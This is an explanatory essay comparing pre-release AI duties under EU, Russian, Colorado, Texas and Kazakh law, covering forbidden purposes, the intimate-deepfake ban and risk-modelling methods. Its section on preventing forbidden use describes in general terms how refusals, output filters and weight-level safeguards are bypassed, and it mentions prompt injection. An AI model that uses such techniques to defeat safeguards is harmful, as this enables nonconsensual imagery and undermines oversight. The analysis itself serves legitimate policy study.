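# Duties before an AI system is released: risk modelling, testing, safe-operation guides and the removal of discriminatory functions

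## Which duties the laws impose, and on whom

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now regulate systems before anyone uses them. They require companies to rule out certain purposes, work out how the system could cause harm, test it, remove features that would discriminate between people, write a guide for safe operation and keep records proving they have done all this. This approach comes from product safety law, which requires makers of lifts, toys and medical devices to show that a product is safe before they sell it. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Russia, Kazakhstan and the US state of Colorado have also passed AI laws, and a group of legal scholars in China has drafted one.

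Many of these duties are not yet binding, and some never will be. In 2025 and 2026, legislators postponed the main duties in the EU, repealed those in Colorado, and cut most of those in the Russian bill before passing it. The first thing to establish about any such rule is therefore whether it is proposed, enacted but not yet applicable, in force, or withdrawn.

The duties fall mainly on two kinds of company. The developer builds, trains or substantially modifies a model or system. The deploying company uses the system in its own business, as a bank does when it scores borrowers. The EU Act calls them "provider" and "deployer", while the Russian draft calls them "developer" and "operator". "Operator" has a broader meaning in the EU Act, where it covers every regulated party.

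### The Russian draft of March 2026

The most compact list of these duties is in a draft law that Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published on 18 March 2026, "On the Foundations of State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technology Applications". It never became law in that form, but it separates the tasks more cleanly than the statutes do. *Закон об ИИ в России*, a briefing by the law firm BGP Litigation, gives the developer of a model five duties:

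- exclude from the model any functional features that can lead to discrimination by behaviour or personal characteristics;
- inform the operator that it may not use the system for forbidden purposes;
- document the model's architecture, logic and limits in enough detail for someone to check that it complies with the law;
- model the potential risks of the expected use;
- set the procedure for maintaining the model and controlling its operating parameters.

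The published text of the second duty required developers to inform "the developer". The briefing corrects this to the operator, the only reading that makes sense.

The first duty is the most ambitious and the least defined. It covers features that *can* lead to discrimination, so a developer could breach it before anyone had been harmed. It also covers discrimination based on behaviour, whereas discrimination law usually protects traits such as sex or ethnic origin. This creates a problem for any system that sorts people by what they have done. For example, a ranking tool that marks down job applicants for employment gaps treats them worse because of past conduct, but an employer might consider that a legitimate criterion. The fourth duty is narrower than its EU counterpart. The draft tied risk modelling to the expected use, while the EU Act also covers foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside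 the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

The operator's list was longer. Before and during use, the operator had to:

- include in its documentation a guide for safe operation, with an express ban on using the system to manipulate behaviour or exploit people's vulnerabilities;
- test whether anyone could use the system for unlawful ends;
- tell users what the system is for and where its limits lie;
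- maintain the system and monitor its operating parameters;
- suspend it at once on finding a threat to life, health, state security, property or the environment;
- keep a log of incidents;
- appoint people responsible for safe operation.

Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes the testing duty as a search for uses that could violate Russian legislation. A system could pass this test for misuse and still give inaccurate or skewed results. Discrimination in hiring is unlawful under Russia's Labour Code, so an operator could have read the duty as covering a biased ranking, but no provision listed in the briefing required anyone to measure bias. The developer had to exclude discriminatory features, but the draft did not specify how the developer would know it had done so.

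### Finding one's role

Besides the developer and the operator, the draft gave duties to two other private parties, the service owner and the user. The service owner, who gives people access to an AI service, had to set access rules, take steps against unlawful use and tell users that they were dealing with an AI system unless this was obvious. Users had to follow those rules and not circumvent the safety mechanisms. Each party's duties were meant to be proportionate to its influence on the result.

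A company therefore first had to work out which role it held, and the law firm KKMP offers a practical way to do this. A company that reaches someone else's model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, is an operator. It remains one if it adds its own logic, such as prompts, filters or a search through its own documents. Once it opens the service to outside users, it is also a service owner. If it built the model, or trained an open model further on its own data and so changed the weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), it may also count as a developer. A company that does all three has all three sets of duties.

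KKMP's "may" reflects some uncertainty about further training, but the draft's definition points towards the stricter answer. *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) reports that the draft defines a developer as anyone engaged in research, design, development, training, testing or modification of an AI model. Read literally, this would include a laboratory that only tests other companies' models, which is unlikely to have been the aim.

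A company's role also decided what it would have to prove after an accident. According to KKMP, developers, operators and service owners were liable for an unlawful result if they knew or should have known that it could occur. They could avoid liability only by proving that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it and had complied with the law. BGP Litigation's briefing describes the test slightly differently, as liability for defects that reasonable diligence would have revealed. Under either version, a company would rely on its documentation, risk model and test results to defend itself in court. An operator that had paid compensation could recover it from the developer by proving that the defect was the developer's fault.

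### A hiring tool under two laws

In an invented example, a small software firm takes an open model, which has several billion parameters, or weights, that anyone can download. The firm fine-tunes the model to rank job applications by training it further on a smaller set of examples. It sells the result to an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year and runs the tool inside its own recruitment software. Recruiters read the applications near the top of the list first and may never reach the bottom. A fault that affects one application in a hundred would affect 100 people a year.

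Under the Russian draft, the firm would very probably have been a developer, because it changed the weights. It would have had to exclude discriminatory features from the model even though it did not control the original training and, in most cases, could not inspect it. The employer would have been an operator, because it runs the system on its own applicants' data. Small changes in the set-up would change these roles. If the firm hosted the tool and the employer only logged in, the firm would also have been the operator and service owner, and the employer would have been a user. If the employer let applicants talk to the tool directly, it would have become a service owner.

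The applicants would have held no role under the draft, but they could have demanded an explanation and a review involving a human when a system made an autonomous decision affecting their interests. According to BGP Litigation's briefing, the older law on personal data, No. 152-FZ, is stricter. Article 16 forbids decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing of personal data, unless the person has consented in writing. It applies to the hiring tool whether or not the AI bills become law.

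The EU Act classifies a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The hiring entry in Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The firm is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of developer's duties, and the employer is the deployer. The company that published the open model has separate, lighter duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The firm does not normally take on those duties. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning for a single task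 takes a tiny fraction of that.

An employer can also become the provider without writing any code. Article 25 of the Act describes three ways in which this happens:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The employer might rebrand the ranking tool and offer it to its suppliers.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original developer's compliance assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the tool on the employer's own past hires could qualify.
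- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer does this when it takes a general chat assistant and has it rank applicants.

In each case the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with its successor and hand over the information its successor needs, unless it had clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

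The two texts divide responsibility very differently on the third route. In KKMP's reading of the Russian draft, responsibility depends on a technical act, so an employer that only writes prompts for a general assistant remains an operator. In the EU, the same employer takes on the developer's duties for a system whose training it knows almost nothing about. The EU approach has some logic because only the employer chose to use the assistant for hiring, but it places the heaviest duties on the party least able to carry them out. The employer may well find it cheaper to buy a purpose-built tool.

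### What survived in Russia

The bill that reached the Russian parliament was a different text from the March draft. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, consultation on the draft ended on 15 April 2026 and a bill "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies" was introduced on 25 June. The State Duma, the lower house, passed it in all three readings in two days, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026), and finished on 8 July. The president then signed it, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported, and the official portal published the 13-article law on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

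The law applies only to large foundation models, which must have at least 1 billion parameters, serve as a basis for other software and suit many different tasks. It imposes specific duties only on developers of models with "sovereign" or "national" status, which makes a model eligible for state support. AEB's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a note by the law firm Firm.One, lists three duties for these developers: take organisational and technical measures to make the model secure, set operating rules, and keep technical documentation.

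Two of the five March duties are recognisable in that list. Documentation is still required, but it now needs to describe only the key parameters and limits. Law firms differ on its purpose. AEB's note describes it as a basis for assessing the model's safety in use, while Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to information security, which is narrower. The duty to set procedures for maintenance and control has become a requirement for operating rules, which cover restrictions, conditions of use, updates and decommissioning. The duty to tell operators about forbidden uses survives, at most, in those restrictions.

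The duties to model risks and exclude discriminatory features have been removed, along with the operator's duties to test, write a safety guide and log incidents. The nearest substitute for risk modelling is the general duty to take security measures, and Denuo notes that the law does not list those measures.

Some protection against discrimination could return indirectly, through the check a model must pass to gain either status. The check covers compliance with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Russian legislation bans discrimination at work, so an examiner could in principle look for it. The law leaves the procedure for the check to the government.

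Very little of the law applies to the hiring tool. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that a company which develops an existing model further can still be a developer, so the software firm might qualify. But it would owe the three duties only if its model had sovereign or national status. National status is conceivable because it allows foreign components under an open licence, though the firm would have to be under Russian control and use Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The firm might also fall outside the law altogether, because a model narrowed to ranking applications may no longer suit "a large number of different tasks"; Denuo reads the law as excluding highly specialised tools. The employer has no duties of the March kind.

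Even the three remaining duties do not apply until 1 March 2027. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) adds that the authorities have set no specific penalties for breaking them. The government may also require certain sectors to use only sovereign or national models. Other models already in use in those sectors on 1 March 2027 could then stay until 1 September 2032 if the data remain in Russia.

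The bill was cut back partly because the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation objected, according to Denuo, that parts of the original contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Businesses also objected, and National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a May revision that lifted the limits on training data. The March draft would have required "trusted" models in state systems and in important critical infrastructure of state bodies. According to ServerNews' *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026), that category was dropped because two security agencies already set requirements for such software. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who heads the government staff, is quoted in www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* as saying that the aim was to give domestic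 developers priority support and bring their products into key sectors faster.

In August the ministry was still seeking powers to regulate AI safety. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) reported the ministry's estimate that developers, service owners and operators would face costs of almost 3 billion roubles. Business lobbyists asked the ministry to exclude online marketplaces because of the expense, but it refused. Experts whom CNews consulted supported the refusal, arguing that ordinary people mostly encounter AI's bad effects when they shop online.

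The new law appears to replace the March draft, though sources disagree. Denuo treats the draft as the original version of the statute, which would make it obsolete. AEB's note, written after the Duma vote, cites it as an example of federal bills still in preparation. If AEB is right, the draft's longer list of duties could return as a second law. Judging by Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026), the implementing rules that the ministry put out for consultation in late November do not restore that list. They cover the two statuses and developers' access to state data for training.

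### Delay in the EU, repeal in Colorado

The EU has kept the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but postponed them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and added a ban on AI that makes intimate deepfakes. The software firm and the employer therefore have until December 2027 to comply. A tool that the firm sells before then comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly.

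The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply did not exist yet. It also wanted to reduce the cost of compliance. It first proposed that the duties start after the standards became available, and no later than the later dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies voiced concern about postponing the core high-risk duties while the technology was moving so fast, and civil society groups called the wider package a rollback of fundamental rights. Both sides had a point, since companies cannot easily comply without the standards, but each year of delay lets more hiring tools onto the market under the old rules.

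Colorado went further with SB 24-205, a 2024 law that was the first broad US state law on AI in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and deploying companies to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deploying companies also had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments, which are written studies of whom their use of a system could harm and how. A company that did all this would be legally presumed to have used reasonable care. Legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect.

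Governor Jared Polis warned in his signing statement that the law would create a complex compliance regime that could hold back the industry. He also objected that it applied to the results of using AI regardless of intent, while discrimination law, in his account, generally prohibits intentional conduct. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court. The law's defenders answered that an applicant rejected by software rarely learns why, and so can hardly prove intent. For hiring tools, their argument seems stronger to me, since a model has no intent that a court could examine.

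The point has particular force for hiring tools, since a model has no intent for a court to examine.

The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and mainly requires companies to inform people about automated decisions, whereas the 2024 law would have required them to show that they had taken care to prevent discrimination. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Summary of 2026 Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) calls the regulation of advances in AI and information technology a strong priority of that year's session.

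### The duties side by side

Kazakhstan is the exception to these delays. Its president signed a law "On Artificial Intelligence" on 17 November 2025, and it has been in force since 18 January 2026 (PwC, *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"*). *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first specialised AI statute in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that also includes Russia. The law places duties on the owners and possessors of AI systems, and much of it consists of general principles. The Chinese text in the table is a non-binding proposal that legal scholars published in March 2024. It shows how Chinese specialists would divide the same tasks.

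| Law | Status in December 2026 | Risk modelling and testing | Discrimination | Guide and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, draft of 18 March 2026 | Proposal; parliament passed a narrower law instead | Developer models risks; operator tests for unlawful uses | Developer excludes features that can lead to it | Operator writes the safety guide; developer documents the model |
| Russia, Law No. 243-FZ | Enacted; developer duties apply from 1 March 2027 | General security measures only | No separate duty | Operating rules and technical documentation, for sovereign and national models |
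| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | In force; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Developer manages risks, including foreseeable misuse, and tests before sale | Developer checks data for bias and corrects it | Instructions for use and technical documentation |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Repealed before it applied; SB 26-189, a disclosure law, applies from 1 January 2027 | Deploying company runs a risk programme and assesses impact | Reasonable care by developer and deploying company | Developer documents uses and limits for the deploying company |
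| Kazakhstan, Law "On Artificial Intelligence" | In force since 18 January 2026 | Owners and possessors manage risks | Principle of fairness and equality | Owners and possessors keep documentation |
| China, scholars' draft of 2024 | Academic proposal without legal force | Risk assessment, stricter for "critical" AI | Principle of fairness and equal treatment | Transparency and explanation to users |

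## Ruling out forbidden purposes

Before any testing or paperwork, a developer has to check whether the law bans its system, or bans a use that the system makes easy. No test result or safety guide can make a forbidden product lawful. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists forbidden practices, already applies, and penalties for breaking it date from August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The software firm in the hiring example has to respect these bans now, well before its high-risk duties start.

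### The EU's list

Two of the bans concern influence over people. One covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The other covers systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An example would be a talking toy that urges children to try dangerous stunts.

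Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a developer can break them without meaning to manipulate anyone. Suppose a lender lets its AI sales assistant learn which wording sells the most loans, and that wording pushes indebted people into loans they cannot repay. The lender may then have a forbidden system, even though nobody planned it.

Four more bans concern biometric data, such as faces and voices. They forbid:

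- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside narrow exceptions.

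Article 5 also bans social scoring and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

A tool that ranks written job applications breaks none of these rules. But suppose the employer asks the firm for a feature that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces and voices in recorded interviews. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 extend the workplace ban to job applicants, so on that reading the feature would be illegal. Judging the tone of a cover letter would not break the ban, because text is not biometric data.

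The European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

### The ban on intimate deepfakes

The newest ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI-made intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It followed a scandal around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X had its Grok chatbot undress real people in photographs. The Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority each opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images such as Grok's, according to a later note by Paul, Weiss.

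The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk duties did not include such a ban. Parliament made the ban a key part of its negotiating position, according to Michael McNamara, one of its lead negotiators, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, quotes him arguing that victims had for too long had to seek a remedy after finding an image, and that the law should stop the images at source.

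Research published after the law passed supports his diagnosis. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including about one in six of the women in Parliament, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait. Many other results were old search records, some for pages that may never have held an image. The brief also criticises existing EU rules because they apply only after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images.

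The new ban, as reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the preamble that explains the law, excludes cartoonish pictures, clothes try-on apps that expose nothing, and mere enhancement of an existing intimate picture. The ban still applies to edits that expose more of the body.

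For developers, the ban applies in two cases, which the law firm Cooley sets out:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

In the second case, the prohibition effectively requires developers to build safeguards into the system. A photo editor meant for holiday pictures can be illegal without good safeguards, even if another editor using the same model is lawful because it has them. The recital adds that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. The ban applies when they put a system on the market or into service.

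The recital sets no failure rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible", and a low rate per request can hide a high risk over many requests. If an editor produces a forbidden image once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A user with a script can make that many attempts in an afternoon.

According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Copying competitors' safeguards is therefore not enough if those safeguards don't work. Developers must also allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards, and must fix weaknesses that users report. The regulation permits testing for child abuse material only where national law provides a defence.

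The ban is narrower for companies that deploy a system, and depends on their own purpose. An advertising agency may use a poorly protected image editor for lawful work, and does not break the ban if the editor accidentally produces an intimate image. The agency would break it by making such an image deliberately, including by bypassing the safeguards of a well-protected tool.

Commentators differ on whether the ban covers private users. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that it does. However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so most people who digitally undress a classmate or colleague will probably fall under criminal law instead.

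Early evidence suggests poor compliance. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found that most of the biggest undressing sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that they tested the ten most popular sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight removed some clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Only one, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline.

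Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research, but anyone can repeat the test. The first-day figures show that website owners did not comply merely because the law had changed, though they are a poor guide to what the ban will achieve in a year. The European Commission is also pursuing the routes by which users reach the apps. It announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had used its powers under a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do to stop the apps spreading.

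### Intent, outcome and notice

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bases its prohibitions on intent. It forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also protects a company from liability when someone else uses its system for a forbidden purpose. Its ban on discrimination also requires intent, and unequal results alone do not prove it.

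The Russian draft of March 2026 required the developer to warn the operator about forbidden purposes. It also required the service owner to bar unlawful use in its access rules and to install mechanisms that restrict content contrary to Russian law, according to BGP Litigation's briefing. The law firm thinks that the draft's ban on circumventing these mechanisms would have covered prompt injection, the use of crafted text to override a system's instructions.

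The table applies the three tests to sexual deepfakes, assuming that the images are unlawful in each place.

| Situation | Texas: intent | EU: intended purpose or foreseeable outcome | Russian draft: notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website exists only to undress people in photos without their consent | Developer breaks the law | Developer breaks the law | Service owner breaks the law; developer does so if it gave no warning |
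| A general photo editor has no safeguards and undresses people on request | Developer does not break the law | Developer breaks the law | Developer complies by warning the operator; service owner breaks the law |
| A user defeats a well-protected photo editor | Developer does not break the law | Developer complies if the safeguards were adequate, but must address the weakness | User breaks the law; developer and service owner have probably complied |

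The second row matters most, because it describes the kind of failure that made Grok notorious. An intent test does not hold that developer liable. A "sole intent" test is also easy to avoid, since a website can offer ordinary photo editing alongside undressing. The Texas test does, however, give honest developers certainty, because they need not guess which safeguards a regulator will later find adequate. A notice test is the least burdensome for the developer, but a warning does not change what the software can do. It also requires an operator or service owner to act on the warning, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home has neither.

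For sexual deepfakes, the EU's test looks the best of the three, because the harm is easy to foresee and the developer is usually best placed to prevent it. The test's weakness is the vague word "adequate", which companies will have to interpret before any court does.

### Five ways to prevent forbidden use

The European Union's recital lists possible safeguards, from cleaning training data to detecting abuse, but does not rank them. They can be roughly ranked in strength by how hard each one is to undo.

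The developer's first option is not to build the function. If the hiring firm never adds facial analysis to its tool, the employer cannot use the tool to infer emotions from faces. The developer of a photo app can likewise leave out the ability to edit uploaded pictures of real people. This works well for a product with fixed features, but less well for a general-purpose model, which picks up abilities from its training data that no engineer chose to add. If the developer publishes the model's weights, somebody else can use them to build the missing function.

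Filtering training data is meant to keep the ability itself out of the model. The developer removes abuse material, and perhaps all nudity, before training begins. A model trained on very few images of naked bodies tends to draw them badly. Removing only the illegal images is not enough, because a model can combine what it learned from pictures of clothed children with what it learned from pictures of naked adults. Removing all nudity prevents this but makes the model worse at medical illustration and figure drawing. Of all the changes to the model itself, filtering holds up best after the model is downloaded, because users cannot simply turn the missing ability back on. They can still add it through further training, often with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what an image model produces and that others can download ready-made.

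Refusal training uses many forbidden requests paired with refusals to teach the model to decline. The model keeps the ability to fulfil those requests, and users of a hosted service can sometimes reach it by rewording a request or placing it in a story. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with a modest number of examples. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them, so the hiring firm should not assume that its ranking tool still refuses everything the original open model refused.

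Output filters are separate programs that check each result, and often each request, and block what looks forbidden. On a hosted service, they can be stronger than refusal training because users cannot remove them and the developer can update them soon after someone finds a gap. But a filter that catches 99% of forbidden images still lets through 100 of every 10,000, and making it stricter blocks more harmless images, such as pictures of beaches or breastfeeding. Users who download a model can also delete its filter. The first public release of the image model Stable Diffusion, in 2022, included a nudity filter that users soon learned to switch off by editing the code.

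Access terms are the weakest safeguard. Users promise to obey the rules, and the developer can close their accounts if it detects a breach. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sensibly advises companies to review their terms together with their technical safeguards and content moderation. Terms alone can provide very little protection. The undressing sites in the December test relied on a checkbox in which users confirmed that they had the necessary consent. Under the recital, any system intended to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, which a tick by the person uploading the photo does not provide.

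A company that hosts its own model can combine all five measures and watch for abuse. A company that publishes the weights loses control of the last three, so its choices about functions and training data matter far more.

### Models without a single purpose

Critics of purpose-based bans object that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to forbid. It can write a contract, retouch a wedding photo or produce an illegal image, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. They compare holding the developer responsible for what users do to holding a camera maker responsible for every photograph.

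The EU responds by asking for safeguards in proportion to foreseeable use. A developer that did not intend the material needs only "reasonable and adequate" measures, and under the recital, what is reasonable depends on the specific system. The camera comparison also fails for hosted models, because a camera maker is absent when someone takes a picture, whereas the company that hosts a model processes every request and can decline it.

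This answer is more convincing for intimate images than for manipulation. Software can usually recognise a naked body, but it cannot easily tell whether a paragraph will comfort a lonely reader or pressure them into a harmful decision, because that depends on the reader and on what came before.

It is also less convincing for downloadable models. Alexandersson points out that the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 5. Someone who adapts an open model and offers a finished undressing tool may therefore fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a company that only publishes the weights, because it refers to AI systems and weights alone may not count as a system. The recital makes some allowance for open releases in its discussion of corrective measures, since a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

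Much will depend on how regulators interpret "significant technical modification". Training a model to undress people takes some skill, but installing an add-on that someone else has trained can take minutes. If regulators treat installation as a significant modification, the original developer faces little legal risk from add-ons. If they do not, the developer may have to show that its safeguards hold up against add-ons already in circulation, which is very hard once the weights are public. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines on the new ban, and is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027.

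## Modelling foreseeable risks

After establishing that its system is lawful, a developer has to work out how the system could still harm people. It does this in a risk model, a written account that describes step by step how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. For the hiring tool, a risk model might describe how a parent who spent two years at home with a child ends up near the bottom of a list that no recruiter finishes reading.

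Article 9 of the EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty of this kind. It covers high-risk systems, so the software firm must comply from 2 December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, most of which already apply.

### The steps in Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the amended text, treats risk management as a cycle that continues for the whole life of the system. The developer must:

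1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after the sale;
4. adopt targeted measures against the risks.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a list of possible harms is not enough without an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is.

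In the first step, the firm might note that the tool could mark down applicants for career gaps, misread foreign qualifications or expose personal data. The second step adds the risks from customers using the tool against the firm's advice. The firm sells it to sort applications that a recruiter then reads, but a busy recruiter may well reject everyone below the top 200 without reading their applications. An employer may also reuse the scores to decide whom to make redundant. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other software, such as a recruitment package that turns every low score into an automatic rejection email.

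Article 9 also ranks safeguards. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training. If the firm can stop the tool from penalising career gaps, it must do so rather than just warn recruiters. The firm must also consider how much technical knowledge it can expect of its customers, which is probably limited because few personnel departments employ a statistician. If the employer recruits apprentices, the firm must also consider the risks to applicants under 18.

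The fourth step refers only to risks from the first step, which concerns the intended purpose. Read alone, it would let a developer estimate the risks of misuse and then do nothing about them. A later paragraph largely corrects this flaw by requiring the developer to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps.

The duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, if an employer decides to interview only graduates of one university, the developer has no duty under Article 9 to prevent it.

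The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk, and it must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", so in practice the developer decides first and a regulator may disagree later. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a different arrangement for advanced AI, in which regulators set limits in advance, developers model the risks and independent experts audit the models. Developers would then not have to guess what is acceptable, but somebody would have to decide openly how many wrongful rejections or deaths society will tolerate, which politicians rarely offer to do.

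Many of the estimates come from tests before release, and the developer must choose the measures and thresholds before running those tests. The cycle starts again whenever something relevant changes. If the firm retrains the tool on newer applications or starts selling it to hospitals, the earlier estimates may no longer hold.

### One sentence in the Russian draft

The Russian draft of March 2026 covered risk modelling in one sentence, which required the developer to model the potential risks of the expected use. According to BGP Litigation's briefing, the draft elsewhere listed factors for assessing a system: its purpose, the likelihood and scale of the risk, its degree of autonomy, its influence on legally significant decisions, and whether it processes public or restricted information. But none of the duties listed in the briefing required the developer to reduce the risks it had found,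 assess those that remained or repeat the modelling, so a company could have complied by writing a risk model and filing it.

The draft's liability rule might have filled part of the gap by giving developers a good reason to look beyond the expected use. Federal bodies would also have collected incident reports and forecast new threats, so the state would have done some of the modelling itself. The draft was due to take effect on 1 September 2027, but parliament left the risk-modelling duty out of the law it passed.

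A small firm can read a short duty without a lawyer, which has some appeal, but the firm could not have known when its risk model was good enough.

### Methods and what each is good for

Engineers developed most risk-modelling methods for nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a complex accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

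A **hazard list** is the easiest place to start, and the firm could draw up its first one in an afternoon. Engineers call the early version a preliminary hazard analysis, and they compile it from checklists and expert judgement while the design can still change. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that allocates public services, for which the list would include biased training data, a central store of personal data and opaque decisions. A list can cover many hazards, but it does not show how each one leads to harm, and it omits any that nobody thought of. Published catalogues help fill those gaps, though Jackson and colleagues note that the large MIT AI Risk Repository has many overlapping entries.

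A **fault tree** works backwards from a harm to its possible causes and is good for finding weak points that different routes to the harm share. Suppose a qualified applicant loses the chance of an interview because of a career gap. For this to happen, the tool must mark the application for rejection and the recruiter must fail to notice the error. The tool's error may come from biased past decisions in its training data or from a program that misreads dates. The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. Here every combination includes the recruiter's failure, so a recruiter who caught every error would prevent all the harm, whereas fixing the date reader would remove only one of the causes.

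An **event tree** runs forwards from a starting event and branches at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. It is the natural choice for estimating how often something will happen. Engineers can join it to a fault tree in a "bow-tie" diagram, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards in between.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers consider how each component could fail and what would follow. An extended version ranks the failures by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. The method suits the program that reads dates from a CV. It works less well for the model itself, because training produces billions of weights without giving each one a function that an engineer could describe.

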